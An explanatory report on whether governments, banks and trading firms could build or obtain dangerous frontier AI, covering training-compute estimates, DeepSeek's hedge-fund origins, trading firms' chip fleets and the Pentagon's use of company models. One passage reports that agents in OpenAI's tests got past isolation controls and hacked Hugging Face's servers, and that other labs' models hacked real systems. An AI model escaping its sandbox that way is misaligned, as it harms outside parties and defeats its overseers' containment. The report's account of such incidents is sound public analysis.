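# Governments and Banks as Builders of Dangerous AI

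## What would count as a government or a bank building dangerous AI?

Most writing about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) concerns technology companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which train most of the world's most capable models. Governments and financial institutions get less attention as possible builders, but they have money, computers and private data, and governments can also give companies orders. A few of these institutions already train models or use versions unavailable to the public.

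Whether a government or bank is building dangerous AI depends on how those terms are defined. A bank that scores loan applications with a small statistical model is not doing what worries AI safety researchers, even if the model is faulty and hurts people, so "dangerous" has to mean something narrower than "harmful when it goes wrong". A state that makes a company hand over a model able to break into well-defended computer systems might count as building dangerous AI even though the state trained nothing, so "building" has to cover more than training.

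### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. This standard changes as AI improves, so it is awkward to write into law. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it came out. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Lawmakers often prefer a fixed threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

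The United States took a different approach in June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an order on government access to new models. The order covers models based on their hacking ability, which officials measure with a classified benchmark. According to R&D World (2026), it leaves the administration to define a "covered frontier model". In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its AI framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

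Developers rarely disclose how much compute a model took. If they reveal its design, one can count the operations directly: for a language model, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes in training. Otherwise one works from the hardware, with a formula that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × training time

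The third factor is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 per cent as the usual range for large runs. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of that peak, 100,000 such chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times as much. An institution with 10,000 of the same chips, running them equally well, could match the GPT-4 figure in two months but would need more than three and a half years to match Grok-3.

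The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is uncertain. It rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run, and Epoch AI uses it as an example of a "speculative" estimate, meaning the true value could plausibly be 31 times higher or lower. When even secondhand reports are missing, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A government might release neither hardware details nor benchmark scores for a classified model, which would leave outsiders with very little evidence for an estimate.

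As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs have probably happened without anyone publishing the details, since Epoch also finds that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 frontier model, "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, gives the same number for 200,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed for three months. It counts 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the total would be half as large in 16-bit arithmetic. No developer has confirmed either estimate.

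A model's size is only an indirect measure of what it can do, and even the most capable models fall short of a competent employee at some ordinary work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index, but Epoch's *Our latest work* reports that neither met its standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work.

### Dangerous capabilities

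A model can fail as an office worker and still be dangerous. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm, such as advanced hacking, help with biological weapons, or acting outside human control. Often the first to announce one is the company that made the model. OpenAI did so on 1 September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it meets either of these conditions:

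- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, with only a high-level goal to work from.

Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that tests the ability to write attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke through the defences of a hardened browser. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, so a sceptic may suspect that the results are partly advertising. But the company held back parts of Astra's development and release for weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, which counts against that suspicion.

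The clearest case of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) acting outside their limits is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During internal security tests, models got past OpenAI's isolation controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

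OpenAI plans for the danger that people will use Astra to attack others and the danger that Astra will attack without instruction. A ministry or bank that got hold of such a model would face both dangers and would have to decide how much protection to keep switched on. In OpenAI's tests with prompts meant to talk a model out of its limits, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The model still has its hacking skills when refusals and filters restrict their use, and a customer with enough standing can ask for a version with fewer of these safeguards.

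### Four routes to a powerful model

An institution can train a powerful model, adapt someone else's, get privileged access to one, or control its maker by law or ownership.

Training a model is the clearest case of building one, and at least one state-owned company has done so at scale. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, trained a model named Metabrain using an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the GPT-4 figure, though Epoch AI labels its estimate low-precision. A partial precedent in finance is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund.

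It is far cheaper to adapt a model by taking one whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) have been released and training it further. R&D World lists new open models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek in about three weeks of April 2026, and a defence ministry or a bank could download one and tune it on its own files. The project would barely show up in compute figures. Epoch's list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP does not count fine-tuned variants separately, so an army's version of a listed model would have no entry of its own.

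Privileged access means being able to use a model, or a version with fewer limits, that the public cannot. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave roughly 50 partners, including Microsoft and Apple, access to its Mythos model, which flagged more than 10,000 serious and previously unknown software flaws. Governments can get privileged access too. The June order calls on developers to provide access up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The hacking scores that OpenAI published for Astra come from the version open to vetted users of its Daybreak Blue programme, while the public gets a default version with tighter limits.

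Shares, licences, emergency powers or pressure over contracts can give control of the company that builds the AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models shows a government moving towards such control. Conner describes the Trump administration's arrangements as a "de facto" licensing system, and a state that can withhold permission has power over a company even if it owns none of it.

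Institutions that never train a model can get the best systems through privileged access or control. Few could catch up by building their own, since five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. An intelligence service with 30 days' use of a model like Mythos would not need its own chips. Mozilla, a Glasswing partner, used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. An intelligence service with the same access could keep the flaws it found secret and exploit them. A law that applies above a threshold of training FLOP would place its duties on the developer and might not cover the service.

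The two routes differ in who makes the final decision. A developer can monitor a privileged customer and end its access, but a government that controls the developer can overrule the developer.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a broader argument about power. It argues that automation will let small groups do things that once took huge workforces, and that most of the gain will go to whichever companies or governments have the best systems. Companies already use some models without releasing them, it notes, though it concedes that strong commercial competition might keep good models available to everyone. Events in 2026 partly support both possibilities. Developers began to restrict their strongest hacking models in April, the same month as that run of open releases, and in September OpenAI released Astra widely but kept its most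 advanced hacking abilities for vetted users.

### Kinds of institution

"Governments and banks" is shorthand for at least eight kinds of institution, with different resources and different masters.

| Institution | What it does | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Fights and deters wars | Its commanders and, in a democracy, elected civilians |
| Intelligence service | Gathers secrets; in some countries also hacks foreign systems | A small circle of officials, legislators or judges, mostly in private |
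| National laboratory | Does research for the state, often on energy or weapons | The ministry that funds it |
| Central bank | Issues money and sets interest rates; in many countries also supervises banks | The legislature, at arm's length |
| Commercial bank | Takes deposits and lends | Shareholders and bank supervisors |
| Hedge fund | Invests clients' money | Its clients and securities regulators |
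| Trading firm | Trades with its own money and has no depositors or outside clients | Its owners and market regulators |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Invests a state's savings | The government that owns the money |

Some institutions belong to both government and finance. A central bank is one, and so is a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on a government's behalf and would most naturally get involved in an AI company by owning part of it. A national laboratory has scientists and supercomputers and could at least try to train an AI model. A military can offer large contracts or invoke the law. A commercial bank will mostly buy access to AI like any other customer, whereas a trading firm has no depositors to protect and so has more freedom to risk its own money on a research project.

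### Seeing, stopping and punishing

How worrying a government's or bank's AI system is depends partly on whether an outside body can inspect it, stop it, and punish its misuse.

Access for inspection is the easiest of these to grant and the easiest to weaken. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, and they published 91 pages. But OpenAI limited them to 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and Axios describes agents still working against OpenAI's own test environment on 19 July. The June order lets officials examine a model before its release if the developer agrees, but gives them no authority to approve or block the launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

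The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with executives of six technology companies, offers outsiders even less. Each company is to monitor its models, check that monitoring with an internal team, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The auditor would see something, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* finds that the one-page text doesn't specify what an auditor must test, set penalties or put a federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a model. Only the companies made commitments. The government signed as host, so a state that held a frontier model would owe nobody an audit under the accord.

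For now, any punishment has to come from older law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will compel executives to testify and hand over documents. But the commission's founding statute exempts banks, which have their own supervisors, and gives it no power over armies or intelligence services.

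## Could a bank or trading firm train a frontier model?

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm, has already come close. It bought thousands of AI chips and opened a laboratory for general-purpose AI, which it turned into DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek's models have since competed with those of the largest American developers. Some trading firms now have more chips than High-Flyer had then, but they use them to forecast prices. The big commercial banks have mostly bought their language models from other companies.

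### From High-Flyer to DeepSeek

According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026), Liang Wenfeng started trading with two university classmates during the global financial crisis. In 2015 he co-founded High-Flyer, a fund that used machine learning to predict market trends. That kind of work runs on the same graphics chips (GPUs) that train chatbots. By High-Flyer's own account, its first cluster had about 1,100 chips and cost about 200 million yuan. The next, begun in 2021, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and a budget of about 1 billion yuan (about $150 million at the time).

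Ma (2025) writes in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* that acquaintances took Liang's chip buying for a quirky hobby. One of his business partners told the *Financial Times* that Liang couldn't explain the plan beyond promising that it would change the game, and that the partner had thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do it. Liang was also lucky to buy the chips before the United States began to limit exports of AI chips to China. A Chinese fund with the same idea two years later could not have legally bought the same hardware.

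In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence, and in July it made the laboratory a separate company. Liang explained his reasons in a July 2024 interview, which Ma quotes. He said Chinese companies had for years made money by applying technology that others had invented, and that this could not last. His goal "isn't quick profits but advancing the technological frontier". He thought China had enough capital but lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people.

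Founders often say this sort of thing to journalists, so it deserves some suspicion. But DeepSeek published its weights and methods, and a fund that wanted a private edge in the markets would have kept both secret. Trading paid for DeepSeek, but as far as outsiders can tell, the fund didn't build it to trade.

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives unusually full figures for training. The company used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

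This figure is the rental price of one training run, though many people took it for the cost of building V3. It excludes earlier research and test runs, salaries, and the price of a cluster. High-Flyer had budgeted roughly 27 times as much for its 10,000 A100s alone. An institution that wanted to repeat the work would also have to pay for the failed experiments.

The same figures make it possible to check the training-compute formula on a real case. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network and leaves the rest idle. About 37 billion parameters work on any one token. The calculation then goes:

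6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing by the chip-hours, converted to seconds, gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. That is a third of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, at the low end of Epoch AI's usual range for large runs. (DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, and against that faster peak it got about a sixth.)

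V3 therefore took about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and a third of the EU AI Act's threshold. Yet DeepSeek, a hedge fund's offshoot, reported that V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the day. Investors came to believe something similar, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January 2025 as news of DeepSeek's cheap models spread. Anyone watching for new frontier developers by counting chips would have missed DeepSeek or noticed it late.

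### DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. It then raised more than $7.4 billion, including about $3 billion from Liang, at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. A larger round followed in the autumn. DeepSeek has not disclosed the sum, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites reports that the company raised about 105.5 billion yuan. It gives a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, or $91.7 billion, while The Straits Times gives a slightly lower one of $86 billion.

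The biggest outside contributors to the autumn round were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, followed by China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities. State capital supplied more than a fifth of the money, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. These investors have gained little say in the company. In the June round, investors had to go through a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no votes and locked them in for five years, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports. The exception was China's state-backed AI fund, which invested about $150 million directly and kept its voting rights. World Journal reports that the autumn round also separated investment from voting rights, gave investors little information and left them almost no room to negotiate. Liang still owns 67.4 per cent of the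 company.

A hedge fund manager controls one of China's leading AI developers, but the hedge fund's profits no longer cover the developer's plans. The two rounds total about 155 billion yuan, some 150 times the budget of High-Flyer's 10,000-chip cluster. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that the largest share will go to a data centre on the scale of a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It also reports that DeepSeek began capping use of its free service on 16 November because it was short of chips. Both claims are second-hand, but they fit the size of the fundraising.

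Even with this money, DeepSeek trails the frontier. Its flagship, V4-Pro, came out as a preview in April 2026 and in full in August. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and a licence that lets anyone download and run it, according to International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The US government regards Chinese AI as a rival, but DeepSeek's own comparisons are consistent with CAISI's estimate. V4-Pro came first in competitive programming, with a rating of 3,206 to GPT-5.4's 3,168, but it scored 37.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4. Analysts also pointed out that several of these comparisons used older versions of the rival models.

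The October revision of DeepSeek's newer and smaller V4.1 Flash scores 45 on a widely used index of general ability, second among 121 large open models, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. V4.1 Flash also tends to invent answers when it lacks the facts, according to the same article. In late November, it ranked 22nd for front-end web development on Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, and two of its Chinese rivals were in the top 20, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

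DeepSeek has stayed within a year of the best models while spending much less per token. *DeepSeek-V4*, the company's 2026 paper on the series, describes the same mixture-of-experts approach as V3, with changes to how the model sends tokens to experts. V4.1 Flash takes this approach further, with 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters active at a time.

### The chips that trading firms hold

Jane Street, an American trading firm, has much more to spend than High-Flyer had. Its trading revenue was a record $39.6 billion in 2025 and $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Both figures come from 杨's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Jane Street's 2025 revenue alone was larger than the roughly $23 billion DeepSeek raised in 2026. Revenue isn't profit, but a firm earning this much could pay for a frontier training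 run without outside funding.

Ron Minsky, who co-heads technology at Jane Street, said in May 2026 that the firm was running tens of thousands of GPUs and expected to have hundreds of thousands soon. He complained that a lack of computing power was holding back many of the firm's experiments and new ideas.

The contracts make his forecast believable. In April Jane Street committed about $6 billion to cloud services from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and bought $1 billion of its shares at $109 each, according to Business Day's *Jane Street in $6bn deal for CoreWeave’s cloud services* (2026). The purchase made Jane Street CoreWeave's fifth-largest shareholder. A week earlier CoreWeave had agreed to supply Anthropic and had expanded its contract with Meta to $21 billion, so Jane Street was competing with two frontier developers for capacity.

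In September Jane Street signed a five-year contract worth around $13 billion with Crusoe, another supplier, for chips to train and run AI, according to people with knowledge of the deal cited in NDTV Profit's *Crusoe Signs Roughly $13 Billion AI Cloud Deal With Jane Street*. Crusoe declined to comment and Jane Street didn't respond.

Spread evenly, the Crusoe contract costs $2.6 billion a year, less than 7 per cent of Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, $2.6 billion would rent about 148,000 chips around the clock for a year. The newest chips cost more per hour, so the real number is probably lower, but this estimate is of the same order of magnitude as Minsky's.

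Jane Street also wants more data centres of its own. It already has one in Dallas, and by June it was in early talks with technology, cryptocurrency and finance companies about new sites with 100 to 200 megawatts of capacity, with no location or final size settled. ServerNews' *Трейдинговая компания Jane Street закупит облачные ИИ-мощности CoreWeave на $6 млрд* reports that the firm has been advertising for engineers who have set up large GPU clusters, with posts in six cities from Chicago to Mumbai.

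XTX Markets, a London trading firm, has gone further toward owning its hardware. It has 25,000 AI chips, mostly from Nvidia, and planned to open the first of five data centres in Finland in 2026, with the second due in 2027. XTX is building the complex itself, at a cost of more than $1 billion, so that it can keep training models cheaply as the rest of the industry bids up the price of capacity. These details come from *The Billionaire Math Geek Who Turned AI Into a Money-Printing Machine*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile of the founder, Alex Gerko, published in the *Hindustan Times*.

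XTX has no traditional traders. Its staff maintain deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) that forecast price moves milliseconds, minutes or hours ahead, and the firm uses these forecasts to trade about $250 billion a day. Competitors are also seeking GPUs. Some rent them from newer cloud companies, and others buy them second-hand.

### What those chips could train

Suppose that a firm gave all its chips to one training run for 90 days, that each chip was as fast as an H100, and that the run achieved 35 per cent of peak speed. Thirty thousand chips, a modest reading of Minsky's "tens of thousands", would then produce:

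30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table sets this beside the same sum for XTX's chips and for 300,000 chips, with known or estimated runs for comparison.

| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 (2023), estimate | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Hypothetical: 25,000 chips (XTX) | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Hypothetical: 30,000 chips (Jane Street in 2026) | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
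| Grok 4 (2025), estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 |
| Hypothetical: 300,000 chips (Jane Street's forecast) | 8.2 × 10²⁶ | 39 |
| A 2026 frontier model, unconfirmed estimate | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 62 |

With the chips they have, both firms could in principle train a model well beyond GPT-4, and both would cross the EU's threshold in under two weeks. Neither could match the largest known run in a reasonable time, because 30,000 chips would need about 18 months to reach the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and frontier runs would be larger by then. With 300,000 chips, Jane Street would comfortably pass Grok 4 and reach almost two-thirds of the compute estimated for a 2026 frontier model.

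Several of the assumptions are shaky, and they don't all err in the same direction.

The speed assumed per chip is probably too low for the larger fleet. ServerNews reports that Jane Street's CoreWeave contract includes Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware. Even the previous generation is more than twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At twice the H100's speed, 300,000 chips would produce about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, above the estimate for a 2026 frontier model. But the fleet may also contain many older, slower chips, and Minsky didn't say what he was counting.

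The assumption that every chip works on one run is too generous, and it probably matters more. These firms bought their chips to train trading models and would lose income every day the chips did something else. If Jane Street could spare a quarter of 300,000 chips, the run would use about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half the compute used to train Grok 4.

Minsky has said that no single data centre can get enough power for everything the firm wants to do, so it must build in several places. This also makes it harder to train one model across all its chips, because they have to exchange results constantly and distance slows the exchange. Google has said that it trained a version of Gemini across several data centres, so the problem can be solved, though it would not be easy for a newcomer.

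The planned new capacity gives a sense of how much training compute one site could produce. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling, so 200 megawatts would run about 140,000 of them. Over 90 days, at the same 35 per cent, they would produce about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or three-quarters of the compute used to train Grok 4. A 100-megawatt site would produce half that.

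Money is the smallest obstacle. At $2 per chip-hour, 30,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $130 million, and 300,000 would cost $1.3 billion. Jane Street took in twelve times that larger sum in the first quarter of 2026. Judging by DeepSeek's accounts, research, failed runs and salaries would make the full cost several times higher, but Jane Street could still afford it.

### What commercial banks do instead

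Large banks could afford it too. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had a technology budget of about $18 billion in 2025, though banks spend most of such budgets on keeping existing systems running. Some of the money has gone to LLM Suite, an internal portal. CNBC reported in 2025 that it gives employees access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, combined with the bank's own data and controls. Goldman Sachs opened its GS AI Assistant to staff across the firm the same year, and that also relies on models from outside developers.

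Of the four routes, these banks use ordinary commercial access. They don't own the weights, so if a developer withdrew a model, they would have to switch to another. Sixteen banks in Taiwan have instead joined together on a shared language model for their industry. Sharing makes sense for a tool that helps staff with regulations and paperwork, since no bank gains much from having a better one than the others. It is a poor way to reach the frontier, which takes a huge budget and someone who can decide quickly how to spend it.

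High-Flyer had such a person in Liang, and XTX has one in Gerko, who owns at least 75 per cent of a firm with no outside investors. A bank's chief executive who proposed to spend a billion dollars on a general AI model, with no product planned, would have to explain it to shareholders and bank supervisors. This difference in ownership probably explains more than the difference in technical skill.

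### What a trading firm would still need

A trading firm with enough chips and cash would still be short of people. Liang thought the hard part was organising talent, and he recruited from China's top universities at salaries comparable to ByteDance's. XTX has about 250 employees. It could hire more, and some of its staff already know how to keep thousands of chips busy with deep-learning models, which is a large part of the job. Fewer people have run a single training job on 100,000 chips, and the frontier developers employ most of them. A trading firm could pay those people well, but it would find it harder to offer them the chance to publish, which Liang used to attract researchers.

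Collecting enough training text is easier than it looks, because much of it comes from the public web. Market data would be nearly useless for teaching a model to write or program, and V3 needed 14.8 trillion tokens of text, but DeepSeek collected that text and trained the model within about 20 months of High-Flyer's announcement. A newcomer in 2026 could also use strong open models to filter text and write practice problems, an advantage DeepSeek lacked. Frontier developers' years of records of how people use their products and where the models fail would be harder to copy.

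The lack of a business reason is a more serious obstacle. A trading firm can use a language model to read company filings or help its programmers, but it can get one for very little. DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million input tokens for V4.1 Flash at off-peak times, so a billion tokens of filings would cost $150 to read. If the firm worries about revealing its interests to a supplier, it can download the weights and run the model on its own chips. That removes secrecy as the usual argument for building in-house.

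An open model can't give the firm an edge, because every competitor can download it too. The firm could get one cheaply by training the model further on its own data, and the chips in Finland or Dallas would be more than enough for that. If trading firms end up with powerful general models, they will probably get them this way. Training from scratch would make sense for a firm that expected to be much better at it than DeepSeek or Alibaba, or for an owner who wanted to do it for its own sake. High-Flyer is an example of the second, so a weak business case is not much reassurance about a firm with a single owner.

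The models that trading firms already have would almost certainly not become general ones by themselves. A network learns whatever helps it predict its training data. If the data are prices and orders, more chips will make it better at finding regularities in prices and orders, but it has no way to learn to write a convincing email or break into a server, because the data contain no text or code. A model that must forecast a price milliseconds ahead also has to answer almost instantly, which limits its size, whereas developers of general models have made much of their progress by making them larger. A trading model could still do damage in the markets, but it would lack the dangerous capabilities of a frontier model.

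High-Flyer's history supports the same conclusion. The fund set up a separate group, which built DeepSeek's chatbots by training new models on text rather than adapting the fund's trading models. The group used High-Flyer's chips, money and experience of running a large cluster.

The line may become less clear as trading changes. Jane Street holds some positions for hours or weeks, and according to 杨 it is moving towards longer holds and more complex strategies. Prices may depend only on the order book over a few milliseconds, but over a few weeks they depend on earnings, elections and court rulings. A firm that wants to forecast them has a reason to build models that can read text.

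## What AI do governments build themselves?

No government has announced a frontier model of its own, although governments have more money than any trading firm and the United States owns some of the world's fastest computers. Most governments use models that companies trained, running on servers that meet the government's security rules. A few pay universities, laboratories or start-ups to train smaller ones.

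### Hosting, tuning and training

Journalists and officials often say that a government is "building" a model when it is doing something much smaller.

Hosting means running somebody else's weights on servers the government owns or trusts. To make a hosted model useful on private files, engineers usually add retrieval software, which searches the files for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. The model answers from those passages without any change to its weights.

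Tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, such as intelligence reports paired with analysts' summaries. It changes the model's weights but takes little compute. Training DeepSeek-V3 on one pass over 10 billion tokens of military documents would take about 1/1,500 of the compute used to train it originally, or about an hour on the same 2,048 chips.

A government that wants a model of its own design has to start from random weights and pay for the whole run.

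### The Pentagon's models

In March 2026, the press reported that the Pentagon was building its own alternatives to Claude after falling out with Anthropic over limits on military use. The story came from a Bloomberg interview, relayed by Mint, in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments" and had begun engineering work on these large language models. Installing a model on a military network also takes a lot of engineering, so his words fit hosting models at least as well as training them.

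Later events also point to hosting. On 1 May the Pentagon, which also calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

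Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude by September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports him saying that users of the Maven Smart System, the military's main software for combining intelligence and directing operations, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael has been on the other side of the dispute with Anthropic, so his comparison is not neutral, but it shows that the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's model with other companies' models.

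An AI model on a government network can still depend on several companies. When Claude was one of the few language models approved for classified use, Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the platforms and cloud servers it used, according to Fortune (2026). Palantir also builds Maven.

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work, in December 2025. It first offered Google's Gemini for Government, which uses retrieval and checks its answers against Google Search. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. All three have clearance for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's standard for sensitive but unclassified data. OpenAI says it keeps users' inputs inside the government's environment and doesn't train its public or commercial models on them (Military Times, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, 2026). Officials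 told Defense One they don't intend to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

The site grew quickly. Michael said the Pentagon had 80,000 AI users in December. Two months after the launch, the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed more than a million, and by the end of August the count was 1.7 million. In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than that nine-month total.

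These figures mix people who have ever logged in with people who use the site regularly. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). But his AI office counted 1.6 million people who had used GenAI.mil at all in its first six months. For his figure to be right, nearly all of them would have had to log in daily, so he was probably using "every day" loosely.

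People mostly use the site for paperwork. In its best-known success, nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps produced a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Another official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. He also complained that he couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, but the Pentagon's AI office claims users have deployed hundreds of thousands. Both could be right if most of these "agents" are chatbots with saved instructions and files.

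Some military staff do write software around the models. A team working with the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15, and the Army made a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star that answers recruiters' questions about Army rules. Both examples come from MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

The Pentagon now has less need for the older AI tools it built itself. Years before GenAI.mil, it built GAMECHANGER, a search engine covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents, which Brookings describes as an application of a large language model. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is now closing GAMECHANGER and moving its data to GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini.

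The Pentagon has gone furthest towards a model of its own, with a plan to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until now, models could be used to read classified files but not trained on them. Under the plan, companies would train in secure facilities, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it. The Decoder reports that officials want to try unclassified data first. The result would be a tuned commercial model, and the developer would still have done nearly all the training. The Pentagon hasn't named any model trained on classified data, though it might not announce one if it existed.

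Outsiders are also getting less information. In November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official writing. The new term doesn't mark a technical advance. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's new website names only two of its leaders and that spokespeople wouldn't confirm who runs Maven. Stanley now speaks of "sovereign Super Intelligence", although the models the Pentagon has named belong to companies.

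### The Genesis Mission

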